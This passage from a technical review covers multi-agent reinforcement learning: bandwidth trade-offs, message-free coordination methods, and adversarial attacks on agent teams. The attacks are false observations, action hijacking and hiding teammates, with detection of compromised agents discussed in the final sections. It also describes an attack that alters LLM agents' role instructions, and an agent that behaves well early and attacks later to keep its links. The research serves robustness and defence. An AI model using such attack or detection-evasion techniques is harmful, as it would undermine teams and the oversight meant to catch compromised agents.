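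Shrinking the messages instead of excluding senders keeps every sender's vote but uses more bandwidth. The 2-bit messages described earlier have 128 bits of content and 224 bits of headers, so four senders use 1,408 bits per step. Eight senders that each send half as much content use 2,304 bits, of which 1,792 are headers. Adding a 512-bit signature to every packet widens the gap.

Agents can save bandwidth by taking turns and still give each receiver eight messages to vote on. Four agents send at odd steps and the other four at even steps, while every receiver keeps the latest message from each. Half of the messages in each vote are then one step old. The policy has to train with the same delay, because the certificate guarantees only that the action is one the policy could have chosen from honest messages of that age.

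Gates pose a similar problem, because a compromised agent can send at every step while honest agents often stay silent. If six honest agents each send 30% of the time and two compromised agents always send, honest messages outnumber false ones in only about 26% of steps. A false message also stays in use for longer if receivers reuse an agent's last message until a new one arrives.

Voting can lower a team's success rate even without an attack when the team needs every message. Song and colleagues report that a method called MAIC succeeded in 100% of episodes on its own and 5.3% with the voting method AME added. They used a version of Hallway, a task in which agents have to reach a goal at the same time.

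### Claiming a slot from the scheduler

Scheduling is riskier still if compromised agents can influence who gets to send. One of SchedNet's rules (*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) gives slots to the $k$ agents that report the highest weights for their own observations. The rule doesn't prevent a compromised agent from reporting the highest possible weight at every step.

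With four slots, two such agents would raise the share of steps without a guarantee from 21% to 100%. They would also take slots from honest agents, one of which might be the only car near a hazard. With a single slot, a setting tested for performance in the 2019 paper, one compromised agent could keep the rest of the team from sending anything while sending genuine messages itself.

The scheduler of Sun, Steckelmacher and colleagues, which divides a budget of 64 numbers among agents, could have the same weakness. Four agents with equal weights can each send 14 numbers. If one of them could raise its weight to 0.97, leaving the others 0.01 each, it could send 56 numbers and the others two each.

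Conventional radio schedulers can weight an agent by the length of its message queue, which other agents can compare with the traffic it then sends. A claim that an observation is important is harder to check, because the other agents cannot see the observation.

No published work seems to have tested this attack on a learned scheduler, so the size of the effect is unknown. A tester could run a compromised agent with an honest weight and false messages, then with the highest weight and genuine messages, then with the highest weight and false messages. The second run would measure the damage from lost slots alone. One defence is to limit how often any agent may send, but an honest agent watching a dangerous situation develop would then also lose its slot.

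### Adding redundancy back

Compression removes the repetition that lets a receiver recover from errors. Herm, the 2026 method of Song and colleagues, instead adds repetition by spreading each fact over many numbers. With only 32 numbers, the facts interfered with one another and the agents did poorly even without noise. Simpler tasks needed about 128 numbers and harder ones 256.

Song and colleagues also applied this encoding to MAIC, whose agents normally send each other a list of values for possible actions. In this test, noise randomly altered every message, and the table shows how often the team of agents succeeded.

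| Message format | Hallway, no noise | Hallway, strongest noise | StarCraft, no noise | StarCraft, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 100.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 16.6% |
| 256 numbers | 98.4% | 44.6% | | |
| 512 numbers | 100.0% | 85.5% | | |
| 1,024 numbers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 70.6% | 34.6% |

Longer messages resisted noise better, but in StarCraft the conversion lowered performance by eight points when there was no noise. At 32 bits per number, a message of 1,024 numbers takes 32,768 bits, so ten agents each sending ten messages a second would need 3.3 Mbit/s before headers. That is more than the slowest setting of the vehicle radio described earlier. Digital radios also add their own error-correcting bits, so a fair test would give the original list the same total number of bits as the longer message.

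Whether redundancy helps against a deliberate attack depends on the attacker's limits. Suppose a fact is spread evenly over $d$ numbers, and the receiver adds up the evidence from all of them. The total evidence grows in proportion to $d$, while the random noise in it grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can move the whole message only a fixed straight-line distance can also shift the total only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. But an attacker who can move every number by a fixed amount can shift the total in proportion to $d$, so longer messages give no advantage against this attacker.

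Herm's results under gradient attacks fit this. In one StarCraft task, a one-step attack cut its win rate from 79.0% to 25.1%, while a five-step attack, normally the stronger kind, cut it only to 58.5%. According to the formulas, the one-step attack could move each of 256 numbers by half the messages' typical peak value, for a total straight-line distance of up to eight times that value. The five-step attack was limited to a total distance equal to the peak value.

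A message's length may matter more for robustness than its symbolic format. In a foraging task, Song and colleagues compared symbolic messages with neural ones of the same length. The strongest noise lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points for both, from 96.1% to 81.8% with symbolic messages and from 74.3% to 60.3% with neural ones. Under weaker noise, the success rate fell slightly less with symbolic messages.

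### Removing messages between language models

Teams of language models have a similar trade-off, but their messages use tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) instead of radio bandwidth. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced AgentPrune, which removes messages between such agents. They had found that randomly deleting 10 to 30% of the links between four GPT-3.5 agents could even improve their answers to multiple-choice questions.

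AgentPrune gives each link an adjustable weight. It tries different sets of links and raises the weights of those that lead to better answers, while a penalty favours simple patterns of connection. It then permanently removes the links with the lowest weights. For simpler tasks, it learns the weights from as few as five or ten questions. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced input tokens by 28.1 to 72.8% in two existing systems built on GPT-4, although their token counts for one mathematics test imply a saving of 12%.

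An attack that changed the instructions defining some agents' roles lowered the accuracy of a fully connected team from 83.1% to 78.4%. With AgentPrune, the same team's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.9%. A chain, in which each agent passes its answer to the next, also sends few messages but lost up to 20.8%. One corrupted agent in a chain can affect every agent after it, whereas AgentPrune can keep several routes and remove the harmful ones.

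Because AgentPrune removes links only once, an agent that behaved well during the first questions could keep its links and attack later. The models are also several generations old, and the agents answered questions in text, so the result is weak evidence about vehicles or drones. However, the contrast with the chain suggests that the choice of links can matter more than their number.

### Each saving and its likely effect

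| Saving | How it may help | How it may hurt | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vocabulary | Receivers can correct invalid messages, and testers can try every false one | A compromised agent can still send the wrong valid message | RIAL lost little at the junctions, but Standen and colleagues did not test replaced messages |
| Fewer numbers per message | The attacker has fewer numbers to change | Noise on each number does more damage | Longer messages resisted random noise better in tests by Song and colleagues |
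| Scheduler | An outsider has fewer messages to alter | Votes may lose their clean majority, and a compromised agent may claim slots | Calculation only |
| Gate, or reuse of old messages | The team may learn to act without messages | Corrupted agents may outnumber honest senders, and false messages last longer | Calculation only |
| Fewer links | A harmful agent may lose its influence | The team may depend on a few critical links | Spreading the traffic helped in tests by Ma and colleagues, and AgentPrune resisted attack much better than a chain |
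| No signatures | None | Outsiders can forge messages, and one agent can vote under several names | Follows from how authentication works |

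## Coordinating without messages at run time

Agents that coordinate without sending messages use no bandwidth, which saves more than any code, gate or scheduler, and they never wait for a packet. An attacker has no messages to alter or block, but may still mislead the agents in other ways. Each agent still sees only part of the situation, so it has to get the missing information elsewhere or manage without it.

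Researchers have tried three methods. Agents can exchange messages during training and learn to act without them afterwards. They can signal through actions that their teammates see. Or each agent can infer what its teammates will do from their ordinary behaviour.

### Replacing messages with reconstructions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, take their idea from football and basketball teams, whose players talk a lot when they first train together and later need only watch each other. Their method, TACO, trains each agent to use its own history to reconstruct what its teammates would have told it.

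1. Each agent encodes its own observations and past actions as a vector $h_i$.
2. An attention mechanism combines the vectors of all the other agents into a summary $v_i$, which gives more weight to the relevant ones.
3. A small network tries to reconstruct this summary from $h_i$ alone. Its output is $\hat v_i$.
4. The agent chooses its action from $h_i$ and a mixture of the true summary and the reconstruction:

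$$\bar v_i = \alpha\,\hat v_i + (1-\alpha)\,v_i$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises in equal steps to 1. By the end of training, the agents act on the reconstruction alone and no longer need the channel. The training loss is the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus $\beta$ times the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

Both parts of the loss also train the network that produces $v_i$, so the agents learn messages that are useful and easy to reconstruct. These two aims can conflict, because the easiest message to reconstruct is one that never changes. When Li and colleagues set $\beta$ too high in a StarCraft battle, the agents cooperated less well. Shorter summaries worked better in that battle, probably because they are easier to reconstruct.

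The main comparison is with QMIX-Attention, a team that uses the same base method, QMIX, but shares its vectors without limit at run time. On six StarCraft maps, TACO performed about as well without messages as QMIX-Attention did with them, and on one map it did better. On two of the easier maps, plain QMIX, which never uses messages, also came close to QMIX-Attention, so the agents hardly needed to communicate in those battles. TACO also beat QMIX-Attention in three scenarios of a harder StarCraft benchmark with random starting positions, and in three football tasks. Each result comes from four training runs.

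Removing the messages gradually also worked better than removing them all at once. In one variant, the agents received complete messages throughout training and relied on reconstructions only afterwards. They learned more slowly and performed worse, probably because their policy had never been trained on imperfect reconstructions.

How well an agent can reconstruct a message depends on where its teammates are. Two units side by side see nearly the same enemies, so each can work out much of what the other would send. Messages from a unit on the far side of the map are much harder to guess. In the battle that Li and colleagues examined, the attention summary was easier to reconstruct and more useful than a plain average over all units. Giving the agents the complete state of the game did not help them. Li and colleagues warn that TACO may fail when the agents' histories are unrelated. Those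 may also be the cases in which the receiver most needs a message.

### The interaction-world latent

In 2025, Lee and colleagues, whose traffic-junction experiment showed how a poor link or corrupted messages can hurt a team, proposed a method for running without messages. They called it the interaction-world latent (IWoL) and revised it in February 2026. A latent is a vector inside a network that summarises the network's input. In the message-free version, the policy never receives a message, even in training, but the messages serve as a target that the latent has to match.

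1. **Local encoder.** Each agent's network processes its own observation $o_i$ with self-attention, which relates the parts of the observation to each other. It produces an embedding $f_i$ and a first draft of a message.
2. **Training-only messages.** A graph-attention block decides for each pair of agents whether to link them, and removes any link longer than a set distance. The agents exchange and revise their messages over the remaining links for several rounds. The result for agent $i$ is $m_i$, which combines its own information with what it has received.
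3. **Latent.** A second encoder turns the local embedding $f_i$ into the latent $z_i$, a vector of 32 numbers. It has no access to the messages.
4. **Two decoders.** The interaction decoder tries to reconstruct $m_i$ from the latent. The world decoder tries to reconstruct the privileged state $s_i$, which includes facts that the agent's own observation leaves out, such as the joint angles of a walking robot.
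5. **Loss.** Training adds the errors of both decoders to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_W L_W + \lambda_I L_I$$

$$L_W = \lVert D_W(z_i) - s_i \rVert^2, \qquad L_I = \lVert D_I(z_i) - m_i \rVert^2$$

Here $D_W$ and $D_I$ are the world and interaction decoders, and both weights $\lambda$ are 0.05. The term $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ comes from MAPPO, a standard method for training teams without a channel. MAPPO uses a value network to estimate future reward during training, and in IWoL that network may also take $m_i$ as input.

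After training, the designer discards the graph-attention block, both decoders and the value network. The remaining two encoders and policy need only the agent's own observation. An IWoL agent takes almost exactly as long to decide as a MAPPO agent, but it can take longer to train. Training took eight hours for both methods in a driving simulator, but for a pair of robotic hands it took 13 hours with IWoL and six with MAPPO.

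Lee and colleagues also built a version of IWoL that still sends messages at run time. It uses the message $m_i$ as the latent and trains with only the world decoder.

### Results in ten robot tasks

The tests covered simulated cars, small wheeled robots, four-legged robots and pairs of robotic hands. The message-free version had the highest average reward in seven of the ten tasks, and the version with messages had the highest in the other three. The table shows success rates for seven tasks and includes MAGIC as an example of an earlier method that uses messages.

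| Task | MAPPO, no messages | MAGIC, with messages | IWoL, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cars at an intersection | 97.7% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| Two walking robots pass a narrow gate | 21.7% | 57.2% | 96.4% |
| Two walking robots herd nine "sheep" | 0% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Two walking robots climb a seesaw | 0% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Two hands open a door | 57.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Two hands unscrew a bottle cap | 17.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
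| Two hands throw and catch two objects | 0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

At the intersection, plain MAPPO succeeds 97.7% of the time, slightly more often than message-free IWoL, so a channel could improve this very little. Each car has a laser scanner that gives it the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles, which a message would mostly repeat. In a navigation task with four wheeled robots, each robot knows only its own position and goal, yet both MAPPO and message-free IWoL scored 100% for safety. These two tasks cannot show whether IWoL replaces messages, because a team can do them well without any.

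A team with a channel can always ignore it, so its best possible policy is at least as good as that of a team without one. The message-free team's lead in seven tasks must therefore come from training, and it does not show that messages are harmful. Lee and colleagues suggest that the latent benefits from learning about teammates and the world together. The two versions also have different networks and losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the messages.

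Part of the advantage over MAGIC comes from the world decoder. When Lee and colleagues added one to MAGIC and CommFormer, both improved in most tasks. Removing either decoder from message-free IWoL greatly reduced its reward in the driving and walking tasks. Privileged information from a simulator can therefore improve training whether or not the finished team communicates.

Tests with larger teams show more clearly what the cars can do with their own sensors. With four vehicles at the intersection, IWoL succeeded in 99.5% of cases without messages and 99.1% with them. With 48 vehicles, it succeeded in 86.6% without messages and 91.0% with them, while MAPPO's success rate fell to 33.5% and MAGIC's to 75.0%. MAPPO's cars had the same sensors as IWoL's, so most of MAPPO's failures came from poor training rather than missing information.

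The 4.4-point gap between the two versions of IWoL may be due to chance. With 32 vehicles, two standard deviations across four training runs came to 16.5 points for one version and 19.0 for the other. If the gap is real, local sensors start to miss something useful when the intersection is crowded.

In another test, five cars looked for spaces in a parking lot while the experimenters reduced the number of other cars each could detect. Message-free IWoL's success rate fell from its normal 63.7% to about 50% when its cars could detect no others. CommFormer's success rate fell about twice as much. A car that detects no others cannot know where the others are, so IWoL's remaining successes must come from careful driving habits and from cases where the cars happened not to meet.

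### What local input cannot contain

A latent computed from an agent's own input cannot contain anything that this input does not reveal. If $s$ is the state and $o$ the observation, any latent $z$ computed from $o$ satisfies

$$I(z; s) \le I(o; s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Training on messages can teach an agent to make better use of $o$, but it can't add to it. The same is true for an agent with a memory, if $o$ stands for its whole history.

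The decoders have to output something even when the observation doesn't determine the answer. For a given observation and an output $d$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-d)^2 \mid o\big] = \operatorname{Var}(s \mid o) + \big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid o] - d\big)^2$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after seeing $o$, and no decoder can reduce it. The second part is zero when $d$ equals the expected state. A perfectly trained decoder therefore outputs an average over all the states that fit the observation.

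An average position can be misleading. Suppose a car at the junction cannot see the side roads, and another car is equally likely to be five cells to its left or five cells to its right. The decoder's best output is the average, a position of zero, which is directly in front, where the other car never is. The policy may still learn from the latent to slow down whenever the other car's position is uncertain, but it cannot learn to brake only when a car is coming.

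The smallest example has two agents and a fair coin. One agent sees the coin, and the other has to name the side that came up. Let heads be 1 and tails be 0.

- The second agent's input is the same every time, so its latent is the same too. The world decoder does best by always outputting 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25.
- If the second agent answers "heads" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is.
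- A one-bit message raises this to 100%. So does any action of the first agent that depends on the coin and that the second agent can see before it answers.

Neither more training nor a better network changes the result. With ten coins, the second agent names all of them correctly once in 1,024 attempts on average.

The coin example also shows a weakness of the gradual method. Under TACO, the second agent receives a mixture of 0.5 and the true value. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the mixture is 0.495 for tails and 0.505 for heads. A network sensitive enough to tell these apart would answer correctly every time until the last step of training, when $\alpha$ reaches 1 and its success rate drops to 50%. A designer who removes messages gradually should therefore test regularly with $\alpha$ set to 1 and ignore the scores from the mixture.

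A small reconstruction error can also be misleading. If a hazard is present in 1% of steps and nothing in the agent's own input reveals it, a decoder that always outputs 0.01 has a mean squared error of only 0.0099, even though it has learned nothing about when the hazard occurs. The tester should separately examine the steps in which a message would have changed the action, because these may be too rare to affect the average much.

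### Signalling through visible actions

An agent without a communication channel can still inform its teammates if they can see it. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) studied pursuers that see each other's positions and chase a faster evader. A pursuer's position serves as a signal, so if one pursuer closes in from the left, another can see that the right side is open and go there.

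Learning this is hard because the pursuers receive a reward only when they catch the evader, which almost never happens at first. Grupen and colleagues therefore started the pursuers out faster than the evader and slowed them down as they improved. They also gave each pursuer experience of successful solo behaviour before it learned to work in a team. The trained pursuers could catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did. The other methods in the comparison failed even when the pursuers moved at 80% of the evader's speed.

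To measure the signalling, Grupen and colleagues calculated how strongly one pursuer's position influenced another's behaviour. They found up to 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods. Some of this figure may not be signalling, because pursuers that react to the same evader move in related ways even if they ignore each other. A tester could check by hiding one pursuer from the others for one step and seeing whether their actions change.

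Positions carry little information and also serve another purpose. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more deliberate code, the Implicit Channel Protocol (ICP). It uses scouting actions, which reveal something about the environment and either leave it unchanged or always change it in the same way. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own, and the scouting action is a hint that tells another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number.

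A scouting action provides information in two ways. It reveals a fact about the environment, such as the colour of a card. The agent also chose this action from several, and teammates who know the code can read a message from that choice. An ICP agent's turn has four steps.

1. The agent decides whether to take a regular action or send information.
2. If it sends, a second network chooses a message $m$.
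3. A fixed mapping $\mathcal{P}$, shared by the whole team, turns the message into a scouting action $u = \mathcal{P}(m)$.
4. The other agents see the action and recover the message as $\mathcal{P}^{-1}(u)$.

Agents in ICP exchange coded messages through their scouting actions, without a message channel. The designer can choose a random mapping from messages to scouting actions at the start and train the agents to use it. Alternatively, the agents first train with a direct channel, and the designer then assigns their messages to scouting actions and trains them further.

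One of the tests, a number-guessing game, shows how much information the choice of action can add. Each of three agents has a digit that only the other two can see, and each may guess its own digit once. Digits are drawn with seven segments, as on a calculator display, and a hint reveals whether one segment of another agent's digit is lit. The hint's content carries at most one bit, but the choice among 14 possible hints, seven for each teammate, can carry up to $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits, more than the roughly 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

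With a suitable code, one hint can inform both teammates. Suppose the first agent sees a 7 and a 5. It adds them and uses its choice of hint to send the last digit of the sum, 2. The agent with the 7 can see the 5, and only a 7 gives a sum ending in 2. The other agent works out its 5 in the same way. Wang, Chen and colleagues call this technique hat mapping, after a puzzle in which players guess the colours of their own hats. It works only if each receiver can see the information that the sender is giving everyone else.

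### What a scouting action costs

Scouting actions take less time and reward than other visible signals, but they still take some. In the guessing game, each hint loses 0.1 points, a correct guess earns 10, and the three agents may give at most 11 hints between them. Teams trained with ICP and a random initial mapping needed 8.63 turns on average, compared with about 12.4 for teams trained with VDN, which has no such mapping. Three of those turns were guesses, so the teams gave about 5.6 and 9.4 hints respectively. Both learned to guess correctly, so in this game ICP saved time and a small penalty rather than preventing failures.

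In other tasks, an agent has to give up a move to send a message. *Revealing Goals*, another of the paper's games, places four agents on a 5 by 5 grid, where each can see everyone's goal except its own. At each step, an agent can either move or send a message by revealing a neighbouring cell. ICP still scored 2.17 times as much as the methods without a code, since an agent that knows where its goal is doesn't have to search for it.

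For the coin, the break-even cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a correct answer is worth $R$ and a visible signal costs $c$. Guessing earns $R/2$ on average, and signalling earns $R - c$. The signal pays if

$$c < \frac{R}{2}$$

A car at the junction could signal by braking for an extra step, but this holds up the traffic behind it. The car has only two actions, so it can send at most one bit per step, and sending a full bit leaves it no choice over how it moves.

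ICP's strongest result is in four-player Hanabi, where hints use up a limited supply of tokens. ICP with hat mapping scored 24.91 out of 25 points and reached the maximum in 91% of games. SAD, a 2019 learning method, had scored 23.81 and reached the maximum in 41.45%. The ICP score comes from the best of several training runs, so an average run would probably do worse. A 2020 method that searches through possible moves during play had already reached 24.96.

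ICP also needs every intended receiver to see the action and identify it correctly, which is possible in a card game but not for a robot whose view is blocked by a wall. Lee and colleagues adapted ICP to three of their robot tasks and let every agent observe the others' coded actions. The best of three versions succeeded in 35.6% of cases in the parking lot, compared with 63.7% for message-free IWoL. The rates were 70.5% and 96.4% at the gate, and 52.5% and 95.0% at the door. None of these tasks has natural scouting actions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ICP performs in the games it was designed for. Wang, Chen and colleagues leave tasks without scouting actions to future work.

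### Inferring what teammates will do

An agent can also learn from actions that its teammates take for their own reasons. If the car ahead brakes, there may be an obstacle. The observer has to know how its teammates usually behave, because they aren't following a code as they would in ICP.

Suppose an obstacle is present 10% of the time. A car brakes in 90% of cases when there is one, and in 20% of cases for some other reason. After seeing it brake, an observer should put the probability of an obstacle at

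$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The observation has more than tripled the probability of an obstacle, but it is still below 50%. Wittner describes the same ambiguity as a general weakness of implicit communication, because agents have to tell deliberate signals from the effects of normal behaviour. According to the 2026 survey, implicit methods also often perform worse than explicit ones, since an action that has to both do the job and inform others may do neither well.

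Lee and colleagues describe several ways to build such an observer. Some methods predict a teammate's next actions. For example, a 2023 method by Gupta and colleagues uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to give the agent a set of likely moves for each teammate. Other methods try to reconstruct a teammate's whole policy from the agent's own observations and rewards. Theory-of-mind methods also model what a teammate believes, including its beliefs about the observer.

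According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, the computation needed to keep explicit beliefs about the state grows exponentially with the size of the game and the number of agents. Using a network to predict intentions directly avoids this calculation but requires far more training data, and prediction errors can mislead the policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues quote a Hanabi score of 19.13 for a theory-of-mind method by Fuchs and colleagues (2021), almost six points below ICP. Inference also takes time because a teammate has to act before other agents can learn from it.

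Some problems require agreement but no inference. The two agents described earlier that have to swap places in a corridor only need a rule for who goes first. The designer can fix this rule in advance, for example by letting the lower-numbered agent go first. *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge and Ji, 2024) uses a similar idea to speed up learning. Its agents push a box and cannot sense each other, so they often push in opposite directions when they explore at random.

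Ge and Ji give all agents the same random number at each training step. The number selects an entry from a shared list, and each entry sets the probability of pushing from each side. The agents then tend to push the same way without exchanging anything, and in simulations they learned faster. Agents can use a shared random number to settle on one of several equally good plans, but they cannot learn from it what another agent has seen, so it would not help with the coin.

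### Which tasks suit each method

The choice depends mainly on where the missing information is and whether the agent that needs it can observe anything related to it.

| Situation | Suitable method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates have similar views and histories | Gradual removal of messages, as in TACO | Units fighting side by side |
| Sensors cover most of what matters, and a simulator can supply the full state in training | IWoL | Walking robots that see each other and the gate |
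| One agent knows a fact, and others can see it take a cheap action | ICP | Hints in a card game |
| Teammates stay in view and their movements matter to the task | Signalling by position | Pursuers that surround an evader |
| Teammates behave predictably, and there is time to watch them | Inference | Cars that give way to each other |
| All agents know the same facts, and several plans are equally good | A rule fixed in advance | Two agents in a corridor |
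| Only one agent knows a fact, and the others cannot observe it or its effects | None of these methods | A drone that finds a target out of sight |

The ten drones described earlier could use several of these methods. A fixed division of the search area needs no messages, and drones that fly within sight of each other can respond when a teammate starts circling. But if a drone finds a target two kilometres from the others, they would see no change, and it would have to fly back to alert them, which may take several minutes.

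The designer of a communicating team can check how much of its message traffic is replaceable. The designer trains a network to predict each message from the receiver's own history, gives the agents these predictions in place of the real messages, and measures how well the team does. If it still does well, the receivers could have worked out most of what they needed. Poor performance may only mean that the policy was never trained on predictions, so the designer should train it on them before deciding that the messages are irreplaceable. The team also has to beat a well-trained MAPPO team on the same task, because a team that never needed messages, like the eight cars at the intersection, would also pass this test.

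## Testing whether a team without messages can still be attacked

Removing the channel rules out message tampering at run time, but the agents still act on sensor readings and rely on each other. An attacker can feed an agent false observations, take over a member and make it behave badly, or interfere with training. In one experiment on a team that never sent messages, attacking a single agent made the team lose every battle.

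### False observations

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a two-step attack on one unit of a five-unit StarCraft army. The units were trained with QMIX and could not send each other messages.

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that picks the victim's actions so that the team earns as little as possible. This step needs no access to the victim's network.
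2. During the battle, the attacker changes the victim's observation until the victim chooses that action itself. This step uses the victim's weights.

Some harmful actions are hard to induce because the victim rates them far below its preferred one. Lin and colleagues therefore penalised the first policy for picking such actions. They also took direct control of the victim, which shows how much less effective an attacker is when it can only alter the victim's observations.

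| What determines the victim's actions | Team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy, no attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action it rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| The learned harmful policy | 9.35 | 0% |
| Its own policy, with false observations | 9.38 | 0% |

Feeding one unit false observations did almost as much damage as controlling it directly. The unit observes 96 features, each between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.33 on average. But the army lost nearly all its battles even when one unit acted at random. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the help of one unit in five, and an army that could send messages would probably have lost too.

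An attacker can also do harm without the weights. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes two such attacks and tests them on 22 tasks, in which agents collect food, fetch shelves in a warehouse or fight in StarCraft. In the first, Misalign, the attacker can read and change the agents' observations but not see their actions. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others', then alters the observations to make these predictions fail. Two StarCraft units may then disagree about which enemy is weakest and split their fire.

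In the second attack, Hadamard, the attacker cannot read anything. It adds a pattern of small changes to each agent's observation, and the patterns are perpendicular to one another so that the agents' errors do not line up.

In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of these attacks matched or beat an attack that had learned to imitate the agents from recorded actions. Misalign came close to an attack with full access to the weights on two of the six StarCraft maps, but Hadamard had trouble beating random noise on three of the six. Observations from 1,000 time steps were often enough to train Misalign.

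Misalign also made the food tasks take longer. With the largest changes, episodes in one task took 286% longer, or nearly four times the normal time. With the smallest changes, the effect on episode length ranged from a 6% decrease to a 34% increase.

Misalign exploits the overlap between agents' observations, which also helps them coordinate without messages. In the warehouse, it became more effective as the agents' field of view grew. The teams that can most easily do without messages may therefore be good targets. But the attacker needs access to many sensors, since Misalign stayed effective only when it targeted at least half the agents.

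### Changing observations and actions together

*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) attacked teams of three and six predators through both their observations and their actions. Its attacker knows the weights, including those of the network that estimates future reward. It first changes the observations to lower that estimate and push the actions away from normal, then changes the resulting actions in the same way.

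Attacking observations and actions together worked better than attacking either alone in 10 of 12 tests on undefended teams. However, the combined attack could change observations by up to 0.02 and actions by up to 0.05, while each single attack could make only one of these changes. When Guo and colleagues varied these limits, changing observations alone by 0.04 did about as much damage as changing observations and actions by 0.03 each.

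The largest loss was 9.9%, from a reward of 194.66 to 175.38. Random changes of the same size lowered the reward to 177.22. The difference of 1.84 between these two lowered rewards is smaller than one standard error, even with 2,500 episodes per condition, because rewards varied so much between episodes. Using gradients to choose the changes may therefore have done no more harm than choosing them at random. The changes were also much smaller than those in the StarCraft attack, so the result does not show that predators are safe from false observations.

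### Hiding teammates from each other

Agents that coordinate by watching each other can be disrupted by blocking their view, much as a team with radios can be disrupted by jamming. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an attack based on this principle and used a method called IBAL to train teams to withstand it.

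The attack splits the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and measures how much one group's actions reveal about what the other sees and does:

$$I(o^{G_1}, a^{G_1}; a^{G_2} \mid \tau) = I(o^{G_1}; a^{G_2} \mid a^{G_1}, \tau) + I(a^{G_1}; a^{G_2} \mid \tau)$$

Here $o$ is the next observation, $a$ the action and $\tau$ the history. The attacker reduces the first term by setting the most informative features of the observations to zero, which in practice hides the other group. It reduces the second by replacing actions in $G_1$ with those least related to what $G_2$ is doing. During training, the groups change from episode to episode, and the attacks on actions become more frequent as the team improves.

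The next table shows the share of battles won when three marines fight three. Wolfpack is an earlier attack that changes one agent's actions and then those of the teammates that react to it.

| Training | No attack | Random changes | Gradient attack on observations | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 96.0% | 45.0% | 76.3% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Against the gradient attack | 94.7% | 56.7% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 1.0% |
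| Against Wolfpack | 97.2% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| IBAL | 98.6% | 62.3% | 87.1% | 70.1% | 78.3% |

Ordinary training and training against other attacks gave almost no protection against the interaction-breaking attack, but the IBAL team still won 78.3% of its battles under it. IBAL also helped against attacks it had not trained on, although the teams trained against the gradient attack and Wolfpack did better against those attacks.

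The attacks differed in strength. The gradient attack changed one agent's features by at most 0.1 at a time, and the random attack replaced one agent's action in 30% of steps. On this map, the interaction-breaking attack hid teammates and also controlled one marine's action at every step. This extra control may explain part of its greater effect. The tests also do not show how IBAL would cope with an attacker that adapted to the finished team.

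### Is a misbehaving agent easy to detect?

Xue and colleagues limited their 2022 study to message attacks because they thought an attacker that works through its actions often behaves in a "bizarre" way and is "easily detectable". They did not test this claim.

Some StarCraft evidence supports them. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the victim left its team at the start and hid until the others were almost defeated. It then walked towards the enemy units and usually backed away once they could see it. The interaction-breaking attack also makes units retreat, while attacks that minimise estimated reward often make them move back and forth. Anyone watching a replay would probably notice these movements.

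The agents in the battle may not know whether a teammate out of sight is hiding, dead or fighting elsewhere, and they have no procedure for dealing with a suspect. Even if they identify a compromised teammate immediately, they still have to win without its help. Training for missing teammates can make this possible. On a map with eight marines a side, IBAL teams won 88.4% of battles with one randomly chosen teammate disabled.

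A 2026 detection result supports Xue and colleagues where the attack is crude. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested a detector for faulty or hostile agents among 100 traffic-light controllers. The detector achieved an AUC-ROC of 0.982 when 10% of the agents always took the same action, and also when 10% carried out a coordinated attack. This score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. With 10 bad agents and 90 good ones, it would put about 16 of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order.

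These controllers do communicate, however, and the detector uses evidence from both their communication and their actions. A silent team could provide only evidence from its actions. Murimi found that the two kinds of evidence complement each other and that neither is best against every attack, so removing communication may make some attackers harder to find.

A detector with a high AUC-ROC score can also raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose it wrongly flags a normal agent in 1% of checks, and it checks eight agents at each of 40 steps. If the errors are independent, about 96% of normal episodes contain at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets the attacker do more without being detected.

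Less is known about attackers that limit how far they depart from normal behaviour. Guo and colleagues argue that spreading an attack over observations and actions makes it harder to detect, because each change can be smaller. They infer this from the size of the changes, but a detector that monitored both observations and actions would have two chances to catch the attack. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* leaves detectability to future work.

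It is also unclear whether message attacks are harder to detect. The false messages that Xue and colleagues plotted were quite different from the genuine ones, so a simple check might have found them.

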